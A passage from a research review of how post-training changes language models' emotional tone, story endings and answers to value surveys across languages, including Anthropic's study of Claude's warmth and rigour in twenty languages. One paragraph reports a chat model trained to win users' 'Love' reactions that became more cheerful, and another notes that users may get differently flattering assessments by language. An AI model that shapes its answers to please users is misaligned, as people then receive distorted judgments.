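Post-training raised frustration scores in Gemma and lowered them in Qwen and OLMo. When the fragments stopped before any emotional language, 6 percent of post-trained Gemma's continuations scored at least 5, compared with 2 percent for its base model and none for post-trained Qwen or OLMo. The fragments all came from Gemma's replies, which may have made it easier for Gemma to continue in the same mood, but the base model of Gemma continued the same fragments.

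A small amount of further training almost eliminated the distress. The researchers used DPO to train Gemma on 280 pairs of puzzle answers, marking the calm answer in each pair as better than the frustrated one. The share of replies that scored at least 5 fell from 35 percent to 0.3 percent across all the tests, including kinds of questions not in the training pairs.

### Flatter sentences and happier endings

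*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared human writing with text from a base model and from each stage of its post-training. The researchers cut off 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* at four points and had four versions of OLMo 32B write the rest. A classifier then assigned one emotion to each sentence. The table shows the percentage of sentences in each group of emotions. The last column is for the finished model, after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

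| Emotion | Human | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (such as anger and disgust) | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
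| Other | 7.3 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

The finished model wrote emotionally flatter prose than the human authors did. It produced far fewer angry sentences, slightly fewer warm ones, and more sad ones.

The figures for the base model are less reliable. Its sentences averaged about 41 words, against 16 for the human authors, and a classifier that gives each sentence one label may treat such long sentences differently. The base model also received only the start of the story, while the others received an instruction to continue it. The later stages are easier to compare. Between SFT and DPO, neutral sentences rose by 8 points, and surprise and curiosity fell by almost half.

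Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B show the same pattern as OLMo. The combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell from 55–68 percent in the base models to 33–39 percent after post-training. The human figure is 41 percent.

Li and colleagues also used stories from a writing workshop and a self-publishing website. In the human versions, this combined share differed by 17.8 percentage points between the most and least emotional of the three collections, compared with only 3.3 points in the finished OLMo model's versions. The smaller difference resembles a uniform temperament, but across kinds of English fiction instead of languages.

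The plots of model-written stories lean positive, unlike their sentences. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024), stories of gradual decline made up 14.6 percent of human stories but 1.3 percent of GPT-4's, while stories of gradual rise made up 4.4 percent of human stories and 13.0 percent of GPT-4's. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked GPT-4o mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries. In most of them, someone in a small town settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition. A plot can be positive while its sentences are flat, because a story can end in reconciliation without emotional language. The studies of plots and sentences also used different models and tasks, and a model that is given the opening of a *New Yorker* story may write in a darker mood to match it.

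Neither of these studies of plots included a base model, so they cannot show that post-training caused the happy endings. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) identifies preference data as a likely source of other story habits. Of 20,000 stories from four current models, 88.3 percent contained words from a set of 11 that includes names such as Elias and settings such as lighthouses. These words are uncommon in published fiction and pretraining text, but they occur in preference data that developers have probably used. Happy endings could also come from preference data, but the study did not test this.

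Outside fiction, the evidence is mixed. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) reports that AI text is consistently more neutral than human text, but that studies disagree on whether it is more positive or more negative. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that when models edited people's essays, positive wording rose by 37 to 54 percent and negative wording by 24 to 38 percent. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), people's sentences averaged 0.135 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Gemma's averaged 0.146, and Llama's averaged 0.160. Only GPT-4o's sentences, which averaged 0.260, were clearly more positive than people's.

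### What post-training adds and removes

Post-training can add cheerfulness when developers reward it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat model that its developers optimised for the chance that users would react to an answer with "Love". After this training, a sentiment classifier rated the model's answers as more positive, and they contained more exclamation marks but were about the same length.

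There is good evidence that the range of emotions a model can express comes from pretraining, and weaker evidence, from one or two base models, that pretraining also makes models lean towards gains and give favourable verdicts by default. Post-training mainly changes how much emotion the assistant shows. It reduced anger and surprise in the story continuations, and both exuberance and spite in Claude. What it adds depends on the training. It gave Claude a reflective tone but added distress in Gemma. Its effect on probability estimates also varied, raising them in Llama models and lowering them in Qwen models.

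## Answers to value surveys in several languages

Post-trained models answer some survey questions about values the same way in every language. Their answers to other questions vary with the language, but these differences seldom match the differences between the people who speak those languages. It is harder to tell whether post-training removes differences that base models have, because many base models choose an answer mainly by its place in the list, and this noise can look like a difference between cultures.

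### Two separate tests

Researchers take a question that people in many countries have already answered, usually from the World Values Survey or the European Values Study, and ask one model the same question in several languages. They can then compare the model's answers across languages to see whether the language changes them. They can also compare its answers in each language with those of people who speak that language.

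A model's answers can vary by language without matching the views of each language's speakers. Suppose 80 percent of people in country A and 40 percent in country B agree that having children is a duty to society. A model that agrees 60 percent of the time in both languages shows no difference between them. If it instead agrees 40 percent of the time in A's language and 80 percent in B's, the difference is as large as the one between the countries but in the opposite direction.

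A model's answers can match a country's survey poorly even if the model inherited its values from pretraining text, because the people who write most of the text in a language may have different values from a representative sample of the country's adults. As with optimism surveys, it is also unclear which country should represent a language such as Spanish or English.

### The same questions in eight European languages

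Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, compared answers across languages in 32 models, some base and some post-trained. They wanted to know whether a model behaves like a polyglot, who has the same opinions in every language, or like a multitude of monolingual speakers who disagree.

The researchers took questions from the European Values Study in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Human translators had written every language version, whereas earlier multilingual studies mostly relied on machine translation. Each question had five possible answers, in most cases from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The researchers listed the answers in all 120 possible orders, labelled them with letters or numbers, and ended the prompt in three slightly different ways. With eight languages, this made 5,760 versions of the prompt for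 each question. They counted the label with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the same prompt always gave the same result.

The researchers measured consistency by how often a model gave its most common answer across all versions of a question. Random guessing would score about 20 percent. All the models answered ten questions. Only seven models, all of them post-trained, scored above 40 percent, and those seven answered 14 more questions. The most consistent was the post-trained Llama-3.1-70B, at 59 percent over all 24 questions. Its score rose to 77 percent when the researchers grouped the answers into agree, neutral and disagree.

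The table shows how two of the post-trained models answered six of the questions. The numbers are counts of the languages in which the model's most common answer was agree, neutral or disagree.

| Statement | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Men have more right to scarce jobs than women | 0 / 0 / 8 | 0 / 0 / 8 |
| Homosexual couples are as good parents as others | 8 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 / 0 |
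| People need a job to develop their talents fully | 7 / 0 / 1 | 3 / 4 / 1 |
| Work should always come before spare time | 2 / 3 / 3 | 0 / 3 / 5 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 1 / 1 / 6 | 1 / 0 / 7 |
| Employers should prefer nationals to immigrants when jobs are scarce | 7 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 7 |

Language changed the models' answers most on statements about work and family duties and least on the statement about men's right to jobs, which all seven models disagreed with in all eight languages. Labat and colleagues suggest that the models may agree with one another on discrimination and the environment because developers train them to avoid harm. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't report the base models' answers to individual questions, and pretraining could produce the same agreement if most writers in all eight languages reject a statement.

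The choice of model can matter more than the language. Llama agreed with the statement about immigrants in seven languages, and Qwen disagreed with it in seven. The English version of the statement is about British people, while the others name their own countries' nationalities. A model's Czech and English answers may therefore differ because they concern different countries' labour markets.

Each question had only one wording per language, so the results cannot separate the effect of a language from the effect of a translator's choices. Labat and colleagues showed that some answers depend on language, but they did not compare the answers with those of human respondents, so their results do not show whether the model's answers in Russian resemble those of Russians.

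### How guessing can look like culture

To find out what drives a model's answers, Labat and colleagues calculated how much each feature of the prompt reveals about them. For language, the formula is:

information from language = H(answer) − H(answer | language)

H is the uncertainty about the answer, measured in bits. It is 2.32 bits if all five answers are equally common. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the language is known. If a model answers the same way in every language, the difference is zero.

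The table compares base models with their post-trained versions on the ten questions that all models answered. Each cell gives the base model's figure first.

| Model | Share of most common answer | Information from language | Information from answer order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.6% → 62.7% | 0.015 → 0.244 | 0.930 → 0.204 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.6% → 44.0% | 0.046 → 0.324 | 0.654 → 0.261 |
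| Qwen2.5-72B | 40.0% → 55.8% | 0.071 → 0.378 | 0.428 → 0.241 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% → 42.3% | 0.244 → 0.466 | 0.303 → 0.253 |
| Mistral Nemo | 30.4% → 40.5% | 0.048 → 0.235 | 0.677 → 0.222 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 20.9% → 25.1% | 0.004 → 0.086 | 1.203 → 0.349 |

In all 14 pairs of base and post-trained models in the study, answer order affected responses less after post-training and language affected them more, though only negligibly more in the smallest EuroLLM model. The figures for order are slightly inflated because chance patterns are more likely among 120 orders than among eight languages, but this affects base and post-trained models alike.

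This is the opposite of what the uniform temperament hypothesis predicts, but it does not show that post-training created the differences between languages. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B chose its answers largely by their position. The five answers appeared in the same 120 orders in every language, so a model that always picked the first one would pick each answer equally often in every language, and knowing the language would give no information about its answers. The base model could have learned different values from French and Russian text without being able to express them by choosing a letter. Post-training may have revealed this existing difference by teaching the model to answer such questions.

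The best evidence of language-specific answers before post-training comes from Qwen2.5-7B. Language was almost as informative about the base model's answers as order was. But the model's pretraining data may have included assistant-style material as well as ordinary human text.

A smaller study could easily have concluded, wrongly, that post-training erased cultural differences. If a base model picks at random among five answers, scored from 1 to 5, and a researcher asks it the same question ten times in each of two languages, the two averages will typically differ by about half a point. If the model answers 4 every time in both languages after post-training, that gap falls to zero, even though it was only due to chance. Repeating the test on the base model would expose the mistake, because a chance gap would change in size and direction.

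Repeating a survey question does not reveal a model's preference for certain answer positions unless the order of the answers changes. Suppose a base model tends to choose the first answer in Czech and the last in French. If the list always runs from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", the model will seem to agree in Czech and disagree in French, however often the question is repeated.

Loss of variety after post-training is hard to interpret. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) asked models to answer World Values Survey questions as particular people from 12 countries, using short descriptions of real respondents. The standard deviation of the base Llama 3.1 70B model's answers was 1.22 times the human one, and supervised fine-tuning reduced the ratio to 0.59. Accuracy hardly changed, from 50.3 to 51.2 percent, and always giving the most common human answer to each question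 would have scored 52.6 percent. The base model's wider spread did not help it predict who would give which answer.

The base model's overall distribution of answers was closer to the human one than that of any other model in the study, so the spread was not pure noise. But Ziaei calculated the spread within each country for each question, so the fall from 1.22 to 0.59 means that simulated people from the same country became more alike, not that the countries did.

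A model's answers can differ little between countries even without much post-training. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested five small and older models, most of them base models, with English sentences that named a country and a moral issue. The models' scores had a variance between 0.004 and 0.021, compared with 0.075 in the World Values Survey. The comparison is rough because the models' scores are differences between log probabilities, while the human scores are ratings. Still, a post-trained model that treats countries alike may do so because its base model did.

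### Fine-tuning in one language, testing in another

In an earlier experiment, *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) tested directly how further training changes a model's values across languages. They used mT5, a small multilingual model without assistant training, and 237 sentences with a gap, derived from World Values Survey questions in earlier research. One sentence is about whether interesting work is important or unimportant. For each sentence, they compared the probabilities of the two possible words in 13 languages, before and after training the model further on text in a single language. This text came from Wikipedia, news articles, the Bible or the Quran, and the model learned from it by filling in missing passages, as in pretraining.

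Fine-tuning on just 2,000 sentences changed 7 to 35 percent of the answers when the text came from news and Wikipedia, depending on the languages, and 9 to 43 percent when it came from the religious texts. On average, only 14 percent of the changes occurred with just one fine-tuning language, so most changes did not transfer the values of a particular language. Some answers may have been nearly tied between the two words, so that almost any further training could have changed them.

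Choenni and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on several languages at once made the differences between its answers in different languages more realistic. They checked whether languages in which the model gave similar answers belonged to countries where people also gave similar answers. The correlation was 0.12 before fine-tuning, between 0.19 and 0.43 after fine-tuning on the Bible in one language, and 0.55 after fine-tuning on it in four. The model's answers themselves still matched people's answers poorly. Further training does not have to make a model's answers more alike across languages, and the mix of languages in the training text may matter.

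Later researchers tested chat models. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave four of them a questionnaire on moral concerns such as loyalty and fairness in eight languages, and found that the answers varied considerably. Labat and colleagues and Ziaei also compared chat models with base models. Unlike Choenni and colleagues, none of these researchers varied only the language of the fine-tuning data. Repeating that design with assistant training would show whether training on example conversations in English makes a model's answers in Korean more American.

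### Do the answers match the speakers?

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared GPT-4o mini's answers in different languages with each other and with people's answers. They used 13 questions on whether acts such as divorce or cheating on taxes can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). For each country, they asked the questions in the languages that human interviewers had used there. They averaged ten answers per question in each language, then weighted each language by its share of those interviews.

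The model's answers varied between languages, and languages with similar answers did not clearly belong to the same families. But this variation did not preserve the differences between nations. The model's answers matched people's answers best for English-speaking and Western European countries. Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, which psychologists call WEIRD, were closer to the rest of the world in the model's answers than in the surveys. Differences among WEIRD countries, and among the other countries, stayed about the same or grew slightly.

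The pattern depended on the subject:

- On bribery, tax cheating and similar acts, the model condemned them almost everywhere, and more strongly than people did.
- On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers in all languages stayed near the range of WEIRD countries. This accounts for most of the convergence.
- On political violence, people in nearly all countries disapproved, but the model's answers varied more between countries than people's did.

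The paper is inconsistent about sexual and medical ethics outside WEIRD countries. One passage describes the model as more restrictive than the local population, but the discussion implies that it was more permissive, since its answers moved towards those of people in WEIRD countries, who are more accepting of these acts. The result for political violence comes from one question with ten answers per language, so some of the extra variation could be random.

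The method also removes some national differences. Mexico, Argentina and Chile all get the same score because interviewers there used only Spanish, and 95 percent of Spain's score comes from answers in Spanish. Answers in English make up 86 percent of Kenya's score and 81 percent of Singapore's. Even if a model had learned exactly how Kenyans and Britons differ, its answers to the same question in English could not reflect that difference. Shared languages cannot explain why countries with no language in common converged. Vicario and colleagues tested only one post-trained model, so they could not determine which training stage caused the convergence.

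Naming a country in the prompt can have a different effect from using its language. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) gave matched Saudi and American personas to JEV, a model that returns probabilities for set answers and writes no text. JEV's answers for the two personas differed less when the questions were in Arabic than when they were in English. The language of the questions affected this difference more than the language of the persona descriptions did.

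*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found an even clearer mismatch. The researchers wrote dilemmas around 12 values that the Chinese state promotes, such as harmony and patriotism, and asked four post-trained models how much they agreed with the choice that upheld the value. Mistral-7B scored 63.6 in Chinese, 88.1 in English and 91.4 in Russian. If it had taken on the values of each language's speakers, its Chinese score would probably have been among the highest. Mistral-7B learned mainly from English text, so it may have understood the Chinese dilemmas less well. The Qwen models, which handle Chinese better, answered more consistently across languages.

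### Swiss votes in four languages

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked models to vote yes or no on 48 Swiss national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. The questions came from the government's information booklets in German, French, Italian and Romansh, so the translations were official. The table shows how often each model voted yes in each language, and the share of referendums on which it gave the same answer in every language, ignoring refusals.

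| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same answer in all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
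| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

A model can score high on consistency across languages simply because it votes the same way on most proposals. Grok voted no on most proposals, so its answers in the four languages would have agreed on about 61 percent of the votes even if they had been independent of each other. GPT-5.4 voted yes about half the time, so independent answers would have agreed on only 13 percent. GPT-5.4's consistency is therefore much stronger evidence than Grok's that the model judged each proposal the same way in every language.

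Consistency across languages may still reflect memorized results more than values. GPT-5.4's German answers matched the real result in 97.9 percent of the votes, and a model that had memorized the results would give the same answers in every language. Barmettler compared votes held before and after the models' release dates and found no significant drop in matches for the models with at least eight later votes. But there were few later votes, and figures for this check were published only for Command A and Llama, which are not among the models with nearly perfect consistency.

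The large differences between languages in Llama's and Mistral's answers are also weak evidence about Swiss politics. Llama voted yes on 94 percent of proposals in Italian, so it must have approved most of the progressive proposals and most of the conservative ones. This looks more like a tendency to answer yes in Italian than the opinion of Italian-speaking voters. Mistral refused 42 percent of the Romansh questions, so its yes rate of 82 percent is based on about 28 answers.

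Barmettler also compared the models with voters in German-speaking and French-speaking regions, which often vote differently. The models' German and French answers did not tend to be further apart on the proposals that split the regions most. The correlation between the two differences was −0.23, which could be due to chance. With 48 votes, the test had only about a 55 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, so it cannot rule out a weak match.

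### Forced choices and free writing

A model that must choose from a list may give an answer it would never write on its own. Labat and colleagues used the probabilities of answer labels, but they cite earlier research that found these probabilities do not always match the answers models write out. Their questions included a neutral option, whereas the Swiss models could answer only yes or no. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that the way researchers prompt a model and select its answers significantly affects the results. It recommends letting models reason first and collecting dozens of answers per question.

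The type of question also affects the answers. The models in Barmettler's study agreed most with left-wing parties on Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire about policy ideas, but most of them agreed more with centrist parties when they voted on referendums. A difference between languages on a questionnaire might similarly disappear when the model has to decide on a specific law.

Studies differ on how much rewording a question changes a model's answers. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, with both multiple-choice and open-ended answers, and found models relatively consistent across wordings. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) used only free writing and found that wording mattered a great deal.

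Researchers asked 11 models to write passages for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages, producing about 74,000 passages. Software placed each neutral passage on a line between the same model's arguments for and against, in the same language. This method avoids forced choices and the problem of comparing scales between languages. The wording of the prompt within one language and topic accounted for 88 percent of the variation in the neutral passages' positions. Language and its interactions with topics explained 62 percent of the remainder, and all effects involving the choice of model explained 12 percent of it.

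Cho and Koshiyama had found the reverse for probability estimates, which varied far more between models than between languages. The two results are compatible, because Amayuelas and colleagues measured each neutral passage against the model's own arguments. Their method would therefore not detect a lean shared by a model's neutral passages and its arguments on both sides.

Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic, so no language made models consistently more conservative or progressive. The pattern was similar in all 11 models, and the average of ten models predicted the eleventh fairly well (correlation 0.61). The models may have learned similar associations from similar pretraining text, but they also received the same translated prompts, so an odd word choice in Thai, for example, would have shifted all their answers in the same direction. The researchers found that the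 pattern matched cultural values no better than chance.

The free-writing results therefore match the survey results on the main point that language changes what models write about values, but the changes do not follow the speakers' values. In these tests researchers still chose the topics and told the models which side to take, whereas in real conversations users bring their own problems and a model's values show in the advice it gives.

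## Claude's expressed values in twenty languages

Anthropic measured the values its assistant Claude expresses in ordinary conversations and found that they vary by language. Claude is warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. This is evidence against a uniform temperament across languages, at least in tone. It is weak evidence that the differences come from pretraining text, because the order of the languages does not match how positive human writing is in each, and Anthropic did not test a base model. Claude's positions on contested moral questions seem to vary much less than its tone.

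### From 3,307 values to four axes

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 Claude.ai conversations about subjective tasks, such as deciding whether to take a new job. The conversations took place over two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Anthropic sampled about 5,000 conversations for each of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) in each of the site's 20 most common languages.

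The list of values came from *Values in the Wild* (2025), an earlier study in which Huang, Durmus and colleagues had a Claude model read 308,210 subjective conversations and name the values in the replies. They counted as a value any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply. For example, if a user complains that a job doesn't suit them, a reply that suggests reshaping the role expresses "personal agency", while one that suggests using the job to learn new skills expresses "professional growth". The model found 3,307 different values, and human reviewers judged that the values it extracted fitted the conversations 98.8 percent of the time.

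For the 2026 study, Anthropic's researchers grouped the 3,307 values by hand into 339 broader ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then marked which of the 339 were present in each new conversation. The researchers used dimensionality reduction, a statistical technique, to find values that tend to occur together. Replies that express warmth often express encouragement too, and less often express accuracy, so a reply's position between the two groups can be given as one number on an axis. Four such axes captured the main patterns.

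| Axis | Typical values at the first end | Typical values at the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth–rigour | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency |
| Depth–brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
| Candour–execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimisation |

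People who write in different languages may want different things. If Hindi speakers asked for more condolence letters, Claude would look warmer in Hindi for that reason alone. Anthropic therefore adjusted for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed. In effect, such an adjustment compares a reply with what is usual for that kind of request:

adjusted score = observed score − score expected from the task, topic and user's values

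A condolence letter in Hindi then counts as warm only if it is warmer than condolence letters in general.

### Differences between languages and between models

In Hindi and Arabic, Claude expresses warmth through polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenges assumptions, corrects details and asks for evidence. In Anthropic's example, a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who ask Claude to assess the same business plan may get different ideas of how good the plan is.

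The table sets these results beside the differences between models. The gaps are in standard deviations of the scores across all conversations.

| Axis | Models furthest apart | Gap between them | Languages named at each end | Variation between languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 0.38 | Arabic; English | Lower |
| Warmth–rigour | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 0.27 | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian | Highest |
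| Depth–brevity | Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.37 | English; Arabic | Lower |
| Candour–execution | Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 | – | Dutch; Indonesian | Higher |

Sonnet 4.6 is 0.17 standard deviations on the warm side of the average, and Opus 4.6 is 0.10 on the rigorous side. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random reply from Sonnet 4.6 is warmer than a random reply from Opus 4.6 about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the models did not differ. Each model supplied a third of the conversations, so the three positions must average about zero, which puts Opus 4.7 only about 0.07 on the rigorous side. This conflicts with Anthropic's text, where Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as the most rigorous of the three.

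Anthropic's written results list the languages at the extremes of each axis but not the distances between them. The extremes are unlikely to be due to chance, because each language has about 15,500 conversations and its average has a margin of error of less than 0.02 standard deviations. But with samples this large, a language could reliably rank first for warmth and still differ from the others by too little for a user to notice.

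The models differ most on deference and depth, where the languages differ least. Anthropic thinks its decisions about character training, the part of post-training that shapes Claude's personality, probably contribute to the differences between models. If so, training may set deference and depth similarly in every language, while warmth may depend more on what Claude learned in each language. This is a guess, because the three models may also differ in pretraining. Comparing languages within each model would help test it. If the gap in warmth between Hindi and Russian is about the same in all three, the changes in training between models probably did little to cause it.

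Warmth is also a poor guide to optimism in other senses. Sonnet 4.6, the warmest of the three, gave the lowest probability estimates of the 16 models that Cho and Koshiyama tested.

### Does warmth follow the positivity of human text?

If Claude inherited its tone from human text, it should be warmer in languages with more positive vocabulary. Anthropic's text mentions six of the ten languages that Dodds and colleagues ranked by word happiness. From most to least positive, they are Portuguese, English, Indonesian, Arabic, Russian and Chinese. Of these six, Claude is warmest in Arabic and least warm in English and Russian, with the other three in between.

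This is enough to compare 11 of the 15 pairs. Five pairs are in the same order in both rankings and six are reversed, which is about what two unrelated rankings would produce. For example, Portuguese is ahead of Russian in both, but English has happier words than Chinese, while Claude is warmer in Chinese.

The mismatch is weak evidence against inheritance, because word happiness and warmth of tone are different measures. Anthropic's axis sets warmth against rigour, so Claude could be just as kind in English and still score lower because it corrects more mistakes. The human ranking is also uncertain, and it does not include Hindi, where Claude is warmest. A better baseline would be human-written advice in each language, tagged with the same 339 labels.

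### Possible causes

Anthropic says it does not know which properties of its training data cause the differences. It suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data. The kind of text also varies by language. Professional writing, for instance, may make up more of the data in some languages and may reflect different values. Claude may also be following each language's conversational norms.

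The amount of data could matter even if post-training trains Claude towards the same values in every language. In a language with few training examples, post-training would have less effect and more of the base model's tone would remain. Russian is one of the most common languages on the web, and Claude's responses in it are close to those in English in rigour, as this explanation predicts. But Anthropic names Dutch as the language where Claude leans towards candour, although English has far more text.

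The other two causes would count as inheritance if Claude learned its tone in pretraining. But Claude could also have learned it in post-training, since example conversations in Hindi may be more polite than those in Russian. Applying the same labels to the base model's responses in both languages would help show which stage is responsible, but outsiders cannot do this because Anthropic has not released its base models.

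### How reliable are the language differences?

The labelling is one weakness, because Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels and was also one of the models under study. Hindi speakers choose between more and less respectful words for "you", and a labeller that treats the respectful form as a sign of warmth would find more warmth in Hindi even if the content were no warmer. Anthropic checked some labels by hand. It also tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages, which should show whether the labels change when the content stays the same. According to The Decoder, the company does not rule out some remaining bias.

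The adjustment for users may also miss a lot. In the 2025 study, Huang and colleagues recorded only the values that users stated outright, and found none in 54.9 percent of conversations. If the newer study used the same method, the adjustment would not account for a user who jokes or writes very formally without mentioning any values. People also choose which language to use. An Indian engineer might write to Claude in English about work and in Hindi about family, and the requests could differ in tone in ways that labels for task and topic do not capture.

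Some differences in Claude's replies across languages appear even when the prompts are equivalent, so differences among users cannot explain all of them. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave Sonnet 4.6 the same 12 prompts in six European languages, three times each. When a prompt contained an ambiguous reference, Claude declined to choose a meaning in all three German runs but chose one without comment in Spanish. French replies averaged 266 words and German ones 205, but German often uses one word where French uses several. One assessor judged all the replies, and the study did not include Hindi, Arabic or Russian, so it does not confirm the differences in warmth.

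The four axes capture 15 percent of the variation that remains after the adjustment. That is much more than the 1 percent or so that four of 339 equal shares would cover, but the other 85 percent could include differences between languages that the axes do not capture. The axes also mainly describe how Claude treats a request, so they would not show whether it is more accepting of divorce in one language than in another.

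The Decoder reports that depth and brevity can appear in the same conversation, as can candour and execution, so neither pair are true opposites. Claude's lean towards execution in Indonesian therefore doesn't necessarily mean it is less honest about its uncertainty in that language.

### Whose values does the constitution carry?

Anthropic trains Claude with a constitution, a written set of principles that the model uses to judge and revise its own answers. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, tested whether the resulting values belong to a particular culture. He chose 55 World Values Survey questions that people in different countries answer very differently, on subjects such as religion, gender and political authority, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 each one five times. He then compared its answers with the averages for 90 countries.

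Claude's answers correlated most closely with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States, where Anthropic is based, came 14th, at 0.77. Pakistan (0.29) and Libya (0.28) had the lowest correlations.

Pourdavood also reports that on 31 of 47 questions, Claude's answer was more extreme than the average of any country, and concludes that Claude holds positions "that no human population holds". This is less remarkable because he compared single answers with averages. Claude gave the maximum of 10 when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, and the highest country average was 9.02. Every person in that country who answered 10 was just as far outside the range. Another question, on whether people would object to drug addicts as neighbours, has only two answers, scored 1 and 2. The country averages ran from 1.01 to 1.64, so either answer would have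 fallen outside it. Pourdavood acknowledges that the ends of the scales may exaggerate Claude's extremity. A comparison with individual respondents would show whether many people share its whole set of answers.

He also turned each question into a request for advice. In one, a parent from a traditional family asks what to do after a son comes out as gay. Claude answered each request once with no country named and once for each of 12 countries, named in a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". A Claude model then estimated which position on the survey's scale the advice implied. A human coder who checked 40 of these ratings mostly agreed with them.

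Naming a country hardly changed Claude's positions. The average shift for a country was about 0.11 standard deviations, and no country's shift was statistically significant. In the 545 cases that could be compared with survey data, the position changed 138 times, 83 of them towards the country's own average. Claude left the matter to the user's culture or personal values in only 3.5 percent of its replies.

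Pourdavood suggests that the constitution creates a "value floor" that context cannot shift. His results fit this idea but do not show that the constitution is responsible. Without the instructions telling Claude to complete a survey, refusals rose from 15 to 44 percent of responses, but the answers Claude gave were nearly the same. This suggests that the values come from training and not from the prompt, but it cannot show which stage of training produced them, and Pourdavood accepts that pretraining text or other parts of post-training may have contributed. A constitution may not be necessary to produce such values, since the magazine The Argument found that AI models in general gave mostly liberal, secular answers in six languages.

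*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) varied both the user's country and the language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models gave advice on ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and a disagreement with a manager. Two further models scored the advice from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). When the user named the same country in both versions, Claude's advice scored 0.14 points lower in the local language than in English. This difference is small and only borderline significant after a correction for testing three models. Advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.14 points higher in the local language.

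Claude's advice was also 0.89 points more individualist than the survey answers of the countries' residents. That figure is less reliable than the comparison between languages, which uses only the scores for Claude's advice. Calculating the 0.89 figure requires treating a survey average on, say, the importance of religion as a score for advice about mental health.

Unlike Pourdavood, Jeripity Venkata found that naming a country made Claude's advice noticeably more group-oriented. The studies used different versions of Claude and different dilemmas, so they do not directly contradict each other. Claude may adapt its advice about family duties more easily than its position on whether homosexuality is acceptable.

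### Should values vary by language?

Claude's constitution names values such as warmth, caution and honesty, but does not specify how they should vary between languages. Anthropic says it is not yet sure how much of the variation is desirable, and that deciding would require weighing the views of people who speak those languages.

Some variation between languages is justified because conversational norms differ. A reply that sounds direct in one language can sound rude in another, and a user who feels insulted may ignore good advice. hilaryan (2026), a product manager who works on multilingual AI, argues in *One Model, Many Personalities* that holding every language to the rigour of English would be a bias. She also warns that some of the variation probably comes from the text developers happened to collect, which may not reflect how speakers treat each other.

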